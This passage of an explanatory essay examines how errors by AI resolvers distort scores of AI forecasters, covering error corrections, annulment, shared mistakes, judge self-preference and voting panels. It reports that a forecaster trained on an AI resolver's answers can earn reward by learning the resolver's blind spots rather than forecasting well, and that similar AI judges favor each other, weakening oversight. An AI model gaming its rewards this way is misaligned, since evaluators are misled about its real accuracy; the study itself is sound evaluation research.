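recorded NO: [(1 − b) · S(p, NO) − a · S(p, YES)] / (1 − a − b)

The rates are easy to misplace because, after a recorded YES, the term to subtract uses b, the rate of false NO answers, even though a recorded YES can't be a false NO. Setting both a and b to e gives the simpler formula.

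The idea came from machine learning, where Natarajan and colleagues had used it to train classifiers on mislabeled data. Liu and Chen (2018) adapted it to forecasts in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*. Ferro had published a correction for weather forecasts the year before, and the two formulas are algebraically the same for the Brier score. *Replication Markets* (2020) reports a trial of surrogate scores for forecasts about scientific claims that might never be checked.

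Correcting for the resolver's errors makes scores noisier. Liu, Wang and Chen show that the variance of a corrected score has (1 − a − b)² in the denominator, where a and b are the resolver's two error rates. If both are 5%, the variance is 23% higher than that of the uncorrected score. At those rates, a forecaster who correctly says 0.8 needs about 37% more questions than with a perfect resolver to get an equally precise average. One who correctly says 0.99 needs about seven times as many, because most of the NO answers there are the resolver's mistakes.

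Naveau and Bessac (2018), in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, propose a less noisy alternative. They average the scores for the two possible true answers, weighting each score by the probability of that answer given what was recorded. If the resolver with a 5% error rate records NO for an event that had a 99% chance of happening, the probability that the true answer is YES is 84%. But calculating this requires knowing the 99% chance, which is what the forecasters were supposed to estimate. This method therefore seems better suited to weather data, where long records show how often each outcome occurs, than to one-off questions about politics.

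Both methods need good estimates of the resolver's error rates. Overestimating them creates the opposite bias and rewards exaggerated forecasts. If the scorer assumes a 5% error rate when the true rate is 2%, a forecaster who believes an event is 95% likely gets the best expected score by reporting 98%.

The errors must also be random in the sense defined earlier, and in practice they often aren't. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, which compared AI weather models with a physics-based model on record-breaking heat in 2022. Two standard datasets disagreed about where and when records were broken. One contained 622,799 cases and the other 795,818, and only 317,268 were in both. The AI models forecast records better when scored against one dataset, but the physics-based model had the better Brier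 score for forecasts made three days ahead when scored against the other.

The datasets are most likely to disagree when a temperature is close to the old record, which is also when forecasts tend to be uncertain. Wessel and colleagues therefore estimated separate error rates for ten ranges of forecast probability. With this correction, the AI models came out ahead on both datasets, as they did on readings from 5,778 weather stations. However, the adjusted score is no longer proper, so it can be used to evaluate finished forecasts but might tempt forecasters who know about it to misreport. Wessel and colleagues also warn that the estimates become unreliable when 1 − a − b falls below 0.05. At zero, no correction is possible because the recorded answer carries no information about the true one.

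### What more questions can and can't fix

With enough questions, the luck of individual outcomes and the extra noise from the correction average out, but the bias in uncorrected scores remains. Suppose, as before, that two forecasters say 0.99 and 0.94 on independent events that each have a 99% chance. Without the correction, the one who says 0.99 wins if more than 96.5% of the recorded answers are YES, since 0.965 is halfway between the two forecasts. With a 5% error rate, that forecaster's chance of winning falls from about 30% on 20 questions to about 1% on 440. The corrected score would pick the better forecaster about 97% of the time on 440 questions, and with a perfect resolver 60 questions would be enough for that.

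Hanada and Futami likewise conclude that, for calibration, neither more examples nor averaging several labelers' answers removes the bias in general. Hoga and Dimitriadis found in simulations that tests based on unsuitable scores can get worse as the sample grows.

Some evaluations test their robustness by adding random errors. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) compares the safety of AI models across countries, using a judge to label their answers. It flipped labels at random in 1,000 simulations, at rates based on how often the judge had disagreed with a check. The ranking of models barely changed, with average rank correlations between 0.93 and 0.98. The paper notes that this doesn't rule out systematic bias. The same test would be useful for a forecasting tournament, but it would not detect a resolver that misreads one kind of clause in 200 similar questions. Those 200 errors would all favor the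 same forecasters, and adding more questions with the same clause would not reduce their effect.

### Annulled questions

Annulling questions biases scores when the chance of annulment depends on what happened, whereas annulling at random only makes the sample smaller. Suppose a resolver enters YES whenever it finds a report of an event but can't always confirm that an event didn't happen. It annuls 30% of the questions that should resolve NO and none that should resolve YES. Out of 100 questions with a 50% chance of YES, it will record about 50 YES and 35 NO. The forecast that scores best on average is then 0.59 instead of 0.50, although the resolver never entered a wrong answer. In general, annulment multiplies the odds of a YES by the share of true YES questions that are kept, divided by the share of true NO questions that are kept. If the scorer knows these shares, dividing the score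 on each remaining question by the share kept for that question's answer removes the bias.

A resolver that enters NO when it finds nothing thus favors low forecasts, and one that annuls the question instead favors high ones. The reason for an annulment also matters. In the FutureSearch test, a government shutdown led to an annulment. If a question annulled for that reason was about something a shutdown makes worse, such as delays at an agency, a forecaster who saw the shutdown coming gets no credit for it.

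Annulling disputed questions can also improve everyone's scores. If forecasters average 0.05 on 90 clear questions and 0.25 on 10 contested ones, where lower is better, their overall score is 0.07, and annulling the contested questions lowers it to 0.05. Scores from platforms with different annulment practices are therefore hard to compare.

Questions that are still open cause a similar problem. By June, a question about whether something will happen during the year may have resolved YES, but it usually can't have resolved NO. Scoring only the questions resolved so far therefore favors forecasters who give high probabilities. The remedy is to wait until the deadline before scoring any of the questions that share it.

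Annulling too few questions also causes bias. If 4% of questions have no true answer and the resolver enters NO on all of them, the best report for an event with an even chance falls from 0.5 to 0.48. The corrected score can't fix this, because it estimates the score on the true answer and these questions don't have one.

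## What if the forecaster and the resolver make the same mistakes?

The Gemini agents in the FutureSearch test wrongly recorded NO on the question about Venezuela-related sanctions. Suppose a forecaster had given that question a 10% chance of YES. The forecaster's Brier score, where lower is better, would be 0.01 using the recorded NO but 0.81 using the correct answer, YES.

The forecaster and the resolver share an error when they are wrong about the same question in the same direction. People can share errors too, but AI makes this more likely in three situations. The same model, or models from the same family, may do both jobs. A developer may train a forecaster on answers that an AI resolver recorded, so the forecaster learns the resolver's mistakes. Or the people running the system may check the resolver only against other AIs and miss any mistakes they all make. Each case is circular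 because an AI's judgment is checked against itself or against the judgment of a similar AI.

### How shared errors reverse a ranking

Suppose a resolver gets 5 out of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong. On each of those five, forecaster A gives a probability of 0.9 to the wrong answer and forecaster B gives 0.9 to the true one. Their other 95 forecasts are identical. If we score them by squared error, where lower is better, and use the resolver's answers, A scores 0.01 on each of the five questions and B scores 0.81, so A's average over all 100 is better by 5 × 0.80 / 100 = 0.04. If we use the true answers, B's average is better by 0.04.

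There is a simple formula for the general case. If a forecaster gives probability w to a wrong answer and the resolver records that answer, the forecaster's score is (1 − w)² when it should have been w². The difference is 1 − 2w. With an error rate of e, and w now standing for the average probability that the forecaster gave to the wrong recorded answers,

recorded score = true score + e(1 − 2w)

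This holds whatever caused the errors. For two forecasters, the errors move the gap between their scores by

2e(w for A − w for B)

In the example, that is 2 × 0.05 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.08, which moves B from 0.04 ahead to 0.04 behind. In the extreme case, a forecaster that predicted all the resolver's answers with certainty would get a perfect score of 0 and beat one that was always right.

The correction for random errors makes things worse here. It assumes the resolver's errors are unrelated to the forecasts, so it treats A's lead as real but shrunk by noise, and increases it from 0.04 to 0.044. Asking more questions of the same kind would only make A's lead look more statistically secure.

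### Gemini as forecaster and resolver

In the FutureSearch test, Gemini 3 Pro was both the main resolver and the best forecaster. Bosse and colleagues had one model research each question on the web in October 2025, then gave the research to a forecasting model, which returned a probability without searching further. Gemini 3 Pro came out too late to do its own research, so it used GPT-5's.

| Forecasting model | Model that did the research | Brier score |
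|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | 0.134 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.149 |
| GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5 | 0.155 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.179 |

Bosse and colleagues redrew their questions at random 10,000 times to see how much the ranking depended on which questions they had asked. Gemini 3 Pro came first every time. But each redraw used the same recorded answers, so this procedure can't detect an advantage that comes from the resolver.

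The expert who checked 100 questions found two where the agents had entered YES for NO or the reverse. If that rate held for the whole set, and Gemini 3 Pro gave 0.9 to every wrong answer while GPT-5 gave 0.1, the errors would have moved the gap by 2 × 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.032 in Gemini's favor, more than twice its lead of 0.015. (Forecasts of exactly 1 and 0 would raise this to 0.04.) This is a worst-case calculation, and Bosse and colleagues did not report any such effect. The expert also found two questions that the agents should have annulled, which would have added about 0.016 if Gemini 3 Pro had guessed the agents' answers and GPT-5 had not.

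The real effect is probably much smaller. To account for the whole lead, Gemini 3 Pro would have to have assigned the wrong answers probabilities averaging 37.5 percentage points higher than GPT-5's. That seems unlikely when both models were reading the same research. A 10-point difference would reduce the lead by only 0.004. But this conclusion depends on the error rate, and two errors in 100 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. At 7%, a 10-point difference would reduce the lead by 0.014, nearly erasing it.

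The test's design also helped keep forecasting and resolving separate. The forecasts relied on research from October, while the resolvers searched the web again in January, when they could usually find something definite. This made a forecaster and a resolver less likely to misread the same source in the same way. The resolvers' prompt contained no forecasts.

Opus 4.5, a model from a different company, broke ties, but this offers limited protection because it saw only the 131 questions on which the three Gemini agents disagreed. If something about Gemini led all three to the same wrong answer, no other model looked at the question.

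There is some evidence against a crude form of shared error. The Gemini agents' best-known weakness was to record NO when they couldn't find a report, so a Gemini forecaster that leaned toward NO would have benefited. But all five forecasting models leaned the other way. Their average forecasts were between 37% and 42%, while only 29% of the recorded answers were YES. Missed events can't explain much of this difference, since the expert found just one false NO in 100 questions. The older Gemini models also finished behind both GPT-5 models, so belonging to the resolver's family was not enough to put a forecaster on top. (They were working from different research, which makes the comparison a loose one.)

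Bosse and colleagues do not test whether the forecasters and resolvers shared errors, nor do they rescore the forecasters on the expert's answers. Rescoring would have been easy but would have shown little, because with only two wrong answers, the result would have depended almost entirely on those two questions.

### Self-preference is a different problem

Researchers have mostly studied a related worry, that AI judges favor their own work. This is called self-preference.

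However, a judge may prefer its own bad answer because it can't identify the right one, rather than because it favors itself. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They took cases in which a judge had compared its own answer with a better one from another model. Then they replaced the judge's answer with an equally bad one from a third model and asked the judge to compare again. If the judge chose the third model's answer as often as it had chosen its own, it wasn't favoring itself.

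On a set of open-ended requests, for example, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers an average of 39% of its vote. It gave about 32% to inferior answers from other models, so only 7 points could be due to self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiments of four earlier papers in this way, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant. They estimate that judges' uncertainty explains an average of 89.6% of the self-preference those papers had measured. But Gemma 2 9B still favored its own answers by 23 points.

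Self-preference also seems to depend on the judge having information about which model produced what, even if that information is wrong. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate sets of story constraints that models had picked from a common list, so there was no writing style to recognize. Self-preference disappeared when the sets had no labels, but when they were labeled, judges gave higher scores to sets with their own name on them and lower scores to sets with another model's name, even if the label was false.

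Forecasting has an advantage here, because the resolver doesn't need to see the forecasts. It only has to find out what happened, and a program can calculate the scores. UMA's Optimistic Truth Bot is a partial exception because it checks its answers against the market price. If AI traders set that price, their mistakes could affect the resolution directly.

Hiding the forecasts from the resolver does not prevent shared errors. A resolver that misreads a clause will reward every forecaster that misread it the same way, whether or not it has seen their forecasts. Roytburg and colleagues show that judges often approve wrong answers out of ignorance. This is less reassuring than it first appears, because the same ignorance can lead a model to a wrong forecast.

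### Similar models make similar mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models choose the same wrong answer, using multiple-choice results from 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models both got a question wrong on the first leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they picked wrong answers at random. On the second, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

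Random picking is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people would often choose the same ones too. The measure also doesn't carry over directly to forecasting. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two models that both get it wrong always agree. The relevant measure for forecasting is how often they are wrong on the same questions.

A second experiment by Kim and colleagues is closer to AI resolution. They used the best model from each company as a judge, grading the other models against its answers. Models less accurate than the judge looked better than they were, because a wrong answer was marked correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake. Models from the judge's own company often gained the most. Models more accurate than the judge looked worse than they were, because they got no credit for being right when the judge was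 wrong. A forecaster that understands the criteria better than the resolver does would have the same problem.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether this kind of favoritism extends beyond a single company. Nine judges, working without an answer key, decided whether free-text answers to 8,707 hard questions were correct. One of the judges, the largest Qwen 2.5 model, accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, scored with a key, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model got 51%.

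Goel and colleagues then measured how similar each model was to each judge. Two accurate models will agree on most questions because both are usually right, so the measure counts only agreement beyond what their accuracy would produce. Judges gave higher scores to models that were more like them, including models from other companies. Better models deserve higher scores, but the relationship remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. The correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and tended to be weaker for larger judges, but the study also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

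None of these experiments used forecasting questions. The judges in Goel and colleagues' test also had to work from memory, while a resolver can look things up. An agent that opens the statistics office's website and copies the growth figure is unlikely to be misled by its own beliefs. It is more likely to be misled when the evidence is thin or the criteria need interpreting, as they did with the Iran memorandum. In such cases the resolver relies on the same general knowledge and ways of interpreting text that a similar model would use to forecast.

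### Training a forecaster on an AI's answers

A forecaster can also acquire a resolver's mistakes through training. Reinforcement learning rewards a model based on its forecasts' scores, making it more likely to produce the kinds of forecasts that earned high rewards. In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that the time is right to train forecasters this way on a large scale, and cite experiments by Turtel and colleagues in which reinforcement learning improved forecasts.

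Such training needs many questions. Lee and colleagues explain that outcomes are noisy, so a good forecast often gets a low reward, and that there may be few similar events to learn from. They propose taking questions from prediction markets, public databases such as economic statistics, and news articles collected on the web. The databases provide answers directly, but someone has to work out the answers from the text of news articles. At this scale, a language model is a natural choice for that task.

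Suppose a developer trains a forecaster on thousands of questions about obscure regulatory decisions, and 40% of the questions should resolve YES. But the AI resolver finds reports of only 30% of the decisions that happened and records NO for the rest, so just 12% of the recorded answers are YES. The forecaster earns more reward when it gives low probabilities to events the press is likely to ignore, so it learns to forecast 12% without being told about the resolver's errors.

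| Forecast on every question | Brier score, recorded answers | Brier score, true answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.106 | 0.318 |
| 0.40 | 0.184 | 0.240 |

If a forecaster has learned that its resolver misses obscure decisions, this will also help it score well on new questions whose answers the same resolver records. Testing the forecaster on those questions, which is the usual way to check that it has learned something general, will therefore make it look as though training worked.

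Lee and colleagues describe another difficulty that makes this more likely. It is easier in forecasting than in other kinds of reinforcement learning for a model to earn rewards without learning to reason well, because a yes-or-no answer doesn't show whether the model reached it for good reasons. One way to earn rewards like this is to predict the resolver's habits, which may be much easier than predicting what a regulator will do.

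If a resolver's errors follow no pattern, though, a forecaster can't learn to predict them, and they only bias it toward less confident forecasts. There is also evidence that a model can surpass the one that supplied its training answers. In experiments with 12 pairs of models, Goel and colleagues trained a stronger model on a weaker one's answers, and the stronger model improved more on tasks where the two were less alike. They think this is because the two models have different knowledge. If that is right, a developer should avoid training a forecaster on answers from a closely related model, because the forecaster would learn the least from it and share the most mistakes with it.

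Training only on questions that a database can settle would avoid most of the problem, but the forecaster might then learn little about diplomacy or court cases. A less restrictive option is to train on answers recorded by an AI and test on questions that careful people have resolved. In the example, such a test would show the trained forecaster's score rising from 0.106 to 0.318.

### When only other AIs have checked the resolver

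A developer could try to rule out shared errors by showing that the resolver is accurate. But if the developer checks its accuracy by asking another AI, that AI may make the same mistakes.

Suppose the resolver gets 5% of questions wrong, and so does a second AI used to check it. If their errors are independent, they will disagree on 9.5% of questions, and the resolver will look worse than it is. The disagreement rate falls as the two systems share more errors. If the checker repeats four-fifths of the resolver's errors, they will disagree on only 2% of questions, and a developer who treats that as the resolver's error rate will report less than half the true rate.

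Researchers use agreement between AIs as evidence of accuracy. In *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark*, Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 57,750 engineering questions with answers. To address the concern that AI-based testing is circular, they compared models from different companies, averaged the scores of several AI judges and analyzed how far the leading models agreed. From this they put the risk of hallucination (made-up content) at no more than 1.7%. That limit depends on the companies' models being independent. If all the models have learned the same false rule of thumb, they will agree on it, and their agreement will count as evidence that it is true.

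*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) suggests that a resolver may share the forecaster's mistakes even if it is a different type of AI. It compares language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge, on tasks that human raters also scored. The judges agreed with each other more than they agreed with the raters. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when set to think harder, and a decision model from a second company showed a similar pattern. The paper doesn't establish why. The judges may all have read the instructions too literally or picked up the same assumptions in training. Or the raters may have followed unwritten conventions, in which case some apparent AI errors are really problems with the human answers.

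Human answers are also not always independent of AI. The expert who checked the FutureSearch resolutions had AI assistance but verified its output carefully. If bots come to settle most prediction markets, agreement with Polymarket will increasingly mean agreement with other AIs.

### Would a resolver from another company be enough?

The simplest remedy is to choose a resolver from a different company than the forecasters. *DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that this works. It studied a system that uses AI to write the questions for grading long reports. Such grading can become circular if the same model also produced the reports. The system withstood a test designed to exploit this weakness when it used a different model family and drew its answers from specific documents. The study combined these two measures, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

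On the larger of the two leaderboards Kim and colleagues studied, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, and a shared base architecture added another 7.6 points. Choosing a resolver from a different company than the forecaster should therefore reduce shared mistakes. On the other leaderboard, though, sharing a company added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they gave the same wrong answer 13.5 points more often. This matters because anyone choosing a resolver will want an accurate one, and the forecasters worth testing are accurate too.

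Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. One of Google's models and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

Another defense is that shared errors don't matter for rankings if they help every forecaster equally. Under the formula, these errors don't change the gap between two forecasters who give the same average probability to the wrong recorded answers. This is most plausible for two versions of the same forecaster. On 500 of the FutureSearch questions, for instance, Gemini 3 Pro's score improved from 0.141 to 0.132 when it was also given forecasts on several smaller, related questions. With 2% of answers wrong, shared errors could explain that improvement only if the extra forecasts had raised Gemini's average probability for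 the wrong answers by more than 22 percentage points.

The defense is weaker for forecasters from different families, and weakest when AI forecasters compete with people. If most AI models make similar mistakes, an AI resolver's errors will favor them all about equally and put the people at a disadvantage. Suppose the resolver gets 5% of questions wrong, and the AI forecasters give those wrong answers an average probability of 0.7 while the human forecasters give them 0.4. The errors would then move the gap by 0.03 in the AIs' favor. Lee and colleagues report that in a 2024 comparison, a group of expert forecasters scored 0.096 and one of the best AI models 0.122, a gap of 0.026, so a shift of 0.03 would have put the AI ahead. The best AI and human forecasters are now so close that a much smaller shift could decide which side appears to be winning.

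Good overall agreement with human judgment doesn't rule this out. Li and colleagues describe a case in which an AI judge and human judges ranked 75 systems in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Among the top 20 systems, it was only 0.51. The weak systems had been easy to tell apart from the strong ones, which made the judge look better than it was at comparing the best. (The ranking by Li and colleagues' own system held up well in a similar test.)

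One way to check is to have models from several companies resolve the same questions, then rescore the forecasters against each set of answers. If Gemini 3 Pro leads GPT-5 by 0.015 when a Google model resolves the questions but by only 0.005 when an OpenAI model does, at least one resolver gives answers that favor the forecaster from its own company. If the lead stays the same, this kind of bias probably isn't responsible for it. But the comparison would miss any error that both resolvers make, and finding those errors takes someone who can establish the true answer without relying on either model.

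## Do several AI resolvers do better than one?

If one AI resolver makes mistakes, an obvious remedy is to ask several and record the majority's answer. Suppose three resolvers are each right 82% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right, or if exactly two are, which can happen in three ways:

0.82³ + 3 × 0.82² × 0.18 = 0.551 + 0.363 = 0.914

If three AI resolvers were each right 82% of the time and made errors independently, their majority vote would be right about 91% of the time, with half as many errors as a single resolver. Five such resolvers would be right about 96% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet applied this reasoning to juries in 1785. But if the three resolvers always made the same mistakes, the panel would still be right only 82% of the time.

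### A panel on Kalshi's questions

Kota tested a panel of three models on 1,189 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi markets that had closed since May 2025. A search engine found up to ten sources for each question, none published more than a day after the resolution date. The models read the same sources, and each returned YES or NO with a confidence between 0 and 1. Kota counted the votes two ways, once equally and once with more weight for confident answers. In a separate run, the models debated before giving their final answers.

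| Resolver | Accuracy | Right answers (of 1,189) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.24% | 966 |
| OpenAI model | 82.34% | 979 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 82.42% | 980 |
| Majority vote | 82.93% | 986 |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 83.43% | 992 |
| Panel after debate | 76.11% | 905 |

The majority vote got only six more questions right than the best single model, and the weighted vote got twelve more. Kota calls the weighted vote's gain statistically significant but doesn't report a test of it. The difference between the two votes was not significant (p = 0.07). The 1,189 questions also came from only 703 markets, so they provide less independent evidence than questions from 1,189 separate markets would. With a panel, nobody needs to know in advance which model is best, but the three models were so close in accuracy that this advantage was worth less than two percentage points.

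None of these models was among the strongest available in 2026. Kota's text lists GPT-5 Nano but the results tables list GPT-4o, so it is unclear which OpenAI model Kota used. Stronger models would probably make fewer errors, but they wouldn't necessarily gain more from voting, because models tend to make more similar mistakes as they improve.

### Why the vote gained so little

The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.529 to 0.689, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time, compared with 19% if their errors had been unrelated. All three models were wrong on 114 questions, compared with about 7 if their errors had been unrelated. Those 114 questions account for more than half of the majority's 203 errors, and no voting rule could have corrected them.

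Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula from survey statistics to measure how much independent information a panel contains. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of r,

effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Kota's three models had an average correlation of about 0.6, which makes them worth about 1.4 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 1.7.

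Kohli's own panel of nine models from seven companies was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes on the main test, which asked how one sentence relates to another. The panel scored 72.0% on that test, and its best member scored 71.8%. On two similar tests, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Giving more accurate judges more weight barely helped. Choosing models from different companies didn't make their votes independent, since the strongest correlation was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

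The answer key in these tests was the majority opinion of 100 people, and people disagreed on many of the items, so some of the models' "errors" may have been defensible readings. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only about 2.7 votes. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth four to six votes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also found that no panel reliably beat its best member, even with more capable models.

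Kota's design made shared errors more likely, because all three models read the same sources. Kota did this so that differences in searching wouldn't affect the comparison of how well the models reasoned. But if the search missed the crucial fact, all three models missed it too. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of the 51st season of *Saturday Night Live*. He did, but none of the ten sources mentioned it, and all three models answered NO. On a question about whether the S&P 500 would rise above 6,699.99, all ten sources were forecasts from 2023 and 2024. The models again answered NO, although the index had passed that level.

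Another question was whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut Medicaid by at least $800 billion. The sources suggested cuts of roughly $825 billion, but none confirmed that a bill had become law, so all three models answered NO. Kota attributes this to a shared bias toward caution. The search also failed, since one report of the signing would have confirmed that the bill was law.

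### When each resolver does its own search

The three Gemini agents in the FutureSearch test searched the web separately but disagreed on only 131 of the 1,499 questions. The two agents with identical prompts disagreed on 70 questions, while the third agent, which had a different prompt, disagreed with one of them on 100 and with the other on 102. Changing the prompt therefore produced more disagreement than running the same prompt twice. That isn't always an improvement, because a worse prompt would also cause more disagreement.

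When two of the three Gemini agents agreed and the third did not, Claude Opus 4.5 sided with the majority 74% of the time. The disagreement counts imply that the agents gave three different answers on about ten questions, perhaps because one of them answered that the question should be annulled. That leaves about 121 questions with a majority, and Opus overruled it on about 30 of them.

Bosse and colleagues don't report how often Opus was right to do so, or how accurate a single Gemini agent would have been. The expert checked only the final answers, so the whole system's accuracy of roughly 95% doesn't show how much the panel contributed.

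### Does it help to let them debate?

In the debate version of Kota's experiment, the models first answered separately, then read each other's reasoning, with the names removed, and answered again. The prompt told them to change an answer only if they found a specific mistake in their own reasoning. The panel was less accurate than any of the three models working alone.

Kota blames wrong arguments that persuade other models. In arithmetic, a model can check another's argument step by step, but ambiguous evidence about an event may support a confident wrong argument as well as a correct one. The models sometimes abandoned correct answers, and the OpenAI model did so 26 times.

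But this happened too rarely to explain the drop in accuracy. The models changed only 88 of their 3,567 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. The panel got 81 fewer questions right than the majority vote. Even if every change to a wrong answer had made the panel miss a question, and no change to a right answer had helped it, 36 of the 81 would remain unexplained.

Most of the extra errors seem to have arisen before the debate. In the first round, all three models agreed on 1,002 questions, and the panel got about 198 of these wrong. In the run without debate, they had been unanimously wrong on only 114. The two runs used different prompts, and the debate prompt included an instruction to decide "based only on the evidence provided". This instruction may have made the models answer NO more often when the evidence was incomplete, though Kota doesn't test this. A fairer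 comparison would be between the debate's final answers and a vote on its first-round answers. The small net change in answers suggests that debate made little difference.

Other studies have also found that debate can reduce accuracy. In *SLMJury* (2026), Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava had small language models judge whether solutions to problems were correct. A vote among three models improved on the best single judge by only 0.06 points, and every form of debate tested made accuracy worse. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports an experiment in which debate reinforced what the judges already thought. Judges that started at 91% accuracy rose to 93%, while those that started at 13% fell to 8%.

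Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, explain when debate can beat a vote. It can rescue a correct answer that only a minority gave, or produce one that nobody gave at first, but it can also spoil answers that the majority had right. Its net gain over voting is

(minority right × share rescued) + (nobody right × share fixed) − (majority right × share spoiled)

where "minority right", "nobody right" and "majority right" are the proportions of questions of each kind.

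In Kota's run without debate, the majority was right on 986 questions, only a minority on 89, and nobody on 114. If debate corrected the majority on 40% of the 89, the panel would gain about 36 right answers. If it also led the majority to a wrong answer on just 4% of the 986, the panel would lose about 39. Debate can therefore cause many more new errors in an accurate panel than in an inaccurate one.

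Zhao and colleagues found gains from debate in their own tests. With a small Qwen model, debate averaged 74.8% across eight sets of questions, compared with 71.6% for a vote among 20 answers from the same model. However, more than three-quarters of that gain came from one set of 60 questions about morality.

The best evidence that debate helps comes from Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*. They put three small models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, in a chat room and asked them to reach a consensus. The models estimated how many disks were in a jar, reviewed scientific papers, looked for sabotage in records of AI agents' work, and forecast the 2026 World Cup. On all four tasks, the consensus was more accurate than the average of the models' separate answers.

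The sabotage task is the most like resolution, because the models had to read a record and decide what had happened. But the comparison covered only the 25 records that did contain sabotage, so a discussion that simply made the models more suspicious would have counted as an improvement. (The models had rated the 25 harmless records correctly from the start, and discussion didn't change that.)

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues also tested groups made up of copies of one model on two tasks, and discussion didn't help those groups on either. But copies can benefit from discussion if they have read different documents. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026), Li, Tao and colleagues gave several copies of one model a shared set of documents, plus others that each went to only one copy. The copies then exchanged arguments and cited their documents, without revealing their probabilities.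 Their Brier scores were 13% and 18% better than those of the strongest alternative on two sets of forecasting questions. Most of the benefit of deliberation disappeared when every copy started with the same documents.

Fact-checking is closer to resolution than forecasting is, and using different sources helped there too. In *Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026), two agents debated whether a claim was true, and a third decided if they couldn't agree. Across four sets of 200 claims, the system averaged 71.0% when one agent searched Wikipedia and the other searched the web, and about 63% when both searched Wikipedia or both searched the web. The mixed pair did better on all four sets, but the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, so the size of the gain may not carry over to current models.

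These results suggest giving each resolver a different source to search. On the question about Venezuela-related sanctions, for instance, one agent could have searched the news while another counted entries in the official database. The second agent might then have corrected the first, or at least disagreed with it. *Tool-MAD* also has another agent settle disagreements, so the debaters don't have to reach a consensus. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) likewise uses a separate judge, which can decide that both debaters are wrong.

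### Disagreement as a warning

A panel can be useful even if it is barely more accurate than its best member, because disagreement shows which answers to distrust. For the run without debate, Kota sorted the results by whether the models agreed and whether their average confidence was above or below the median of 0.91.

| Panel's answer | Questions | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, high confidence | 563 | 97.87% | 12 |
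| Unanimous, low confidence | 415 | 75.42% | 102 |
| Split, high confidence | 46 | 56.52% | 20 |
| Split, low confidence | 165 | 58.18% | 69 |

Kota proposes accepting an answer automatically only if the panel is unanimous and confident, which covers 47% of the questions, and escalating the rest to people. This would catch 191 of the panel's 203 errors. If people resolved all the escalated questions correctly, the overall error rate would be about 1%. Escalating only the split votes would leave people with 211 questions to resolve instead of 626, but it would catch only 89 errors.

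The models' confidence was informative only when they agreed. Another AI might be able to settle some of the split votes. *Minority Sentinel* (He, 2026) found that the minority was right in about a quarter of split votes on six reasoning and knowledge tests. A small program trained on records of the models' debates could pick out some of these cases, and 81% of its decisions to overturn the majority were correct. A language model given the same job overturned too many correct majorities and made the results worse overall.

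The 97.87% figure needs to be confirmed on new questions because Kota calculated the confidence cutoff from the same questions used to measure accuracy. Different models, or the same ones with a different prompt, may also report confidence differently, so a cutoff of 0.91 could be too strict or too lax for another panel.

Disagreement is also a poor guide to error on some subjects. The models split about as often on political questions (24%) as on company questions (20%), but the majority was right on 79% of the political questions and only 58% of the company questions. The majority was wrong on 21 of the 50 company questions, but the models split on only 10, so they agreed on a wrong answer to at least 11.

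Checking whether several models agree can't reveal an error they all make. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 items of the main test and wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) had AI judges predict the results of A/B tests, which compare two versions of something, such as a web page. Judges that differed in model or prompt agreed with each other three to four times as strongly as they agreed with the actual results. Resolvers should do better because they can look up what happened, but the Saturday Night Live question shows that this doesn't always help.

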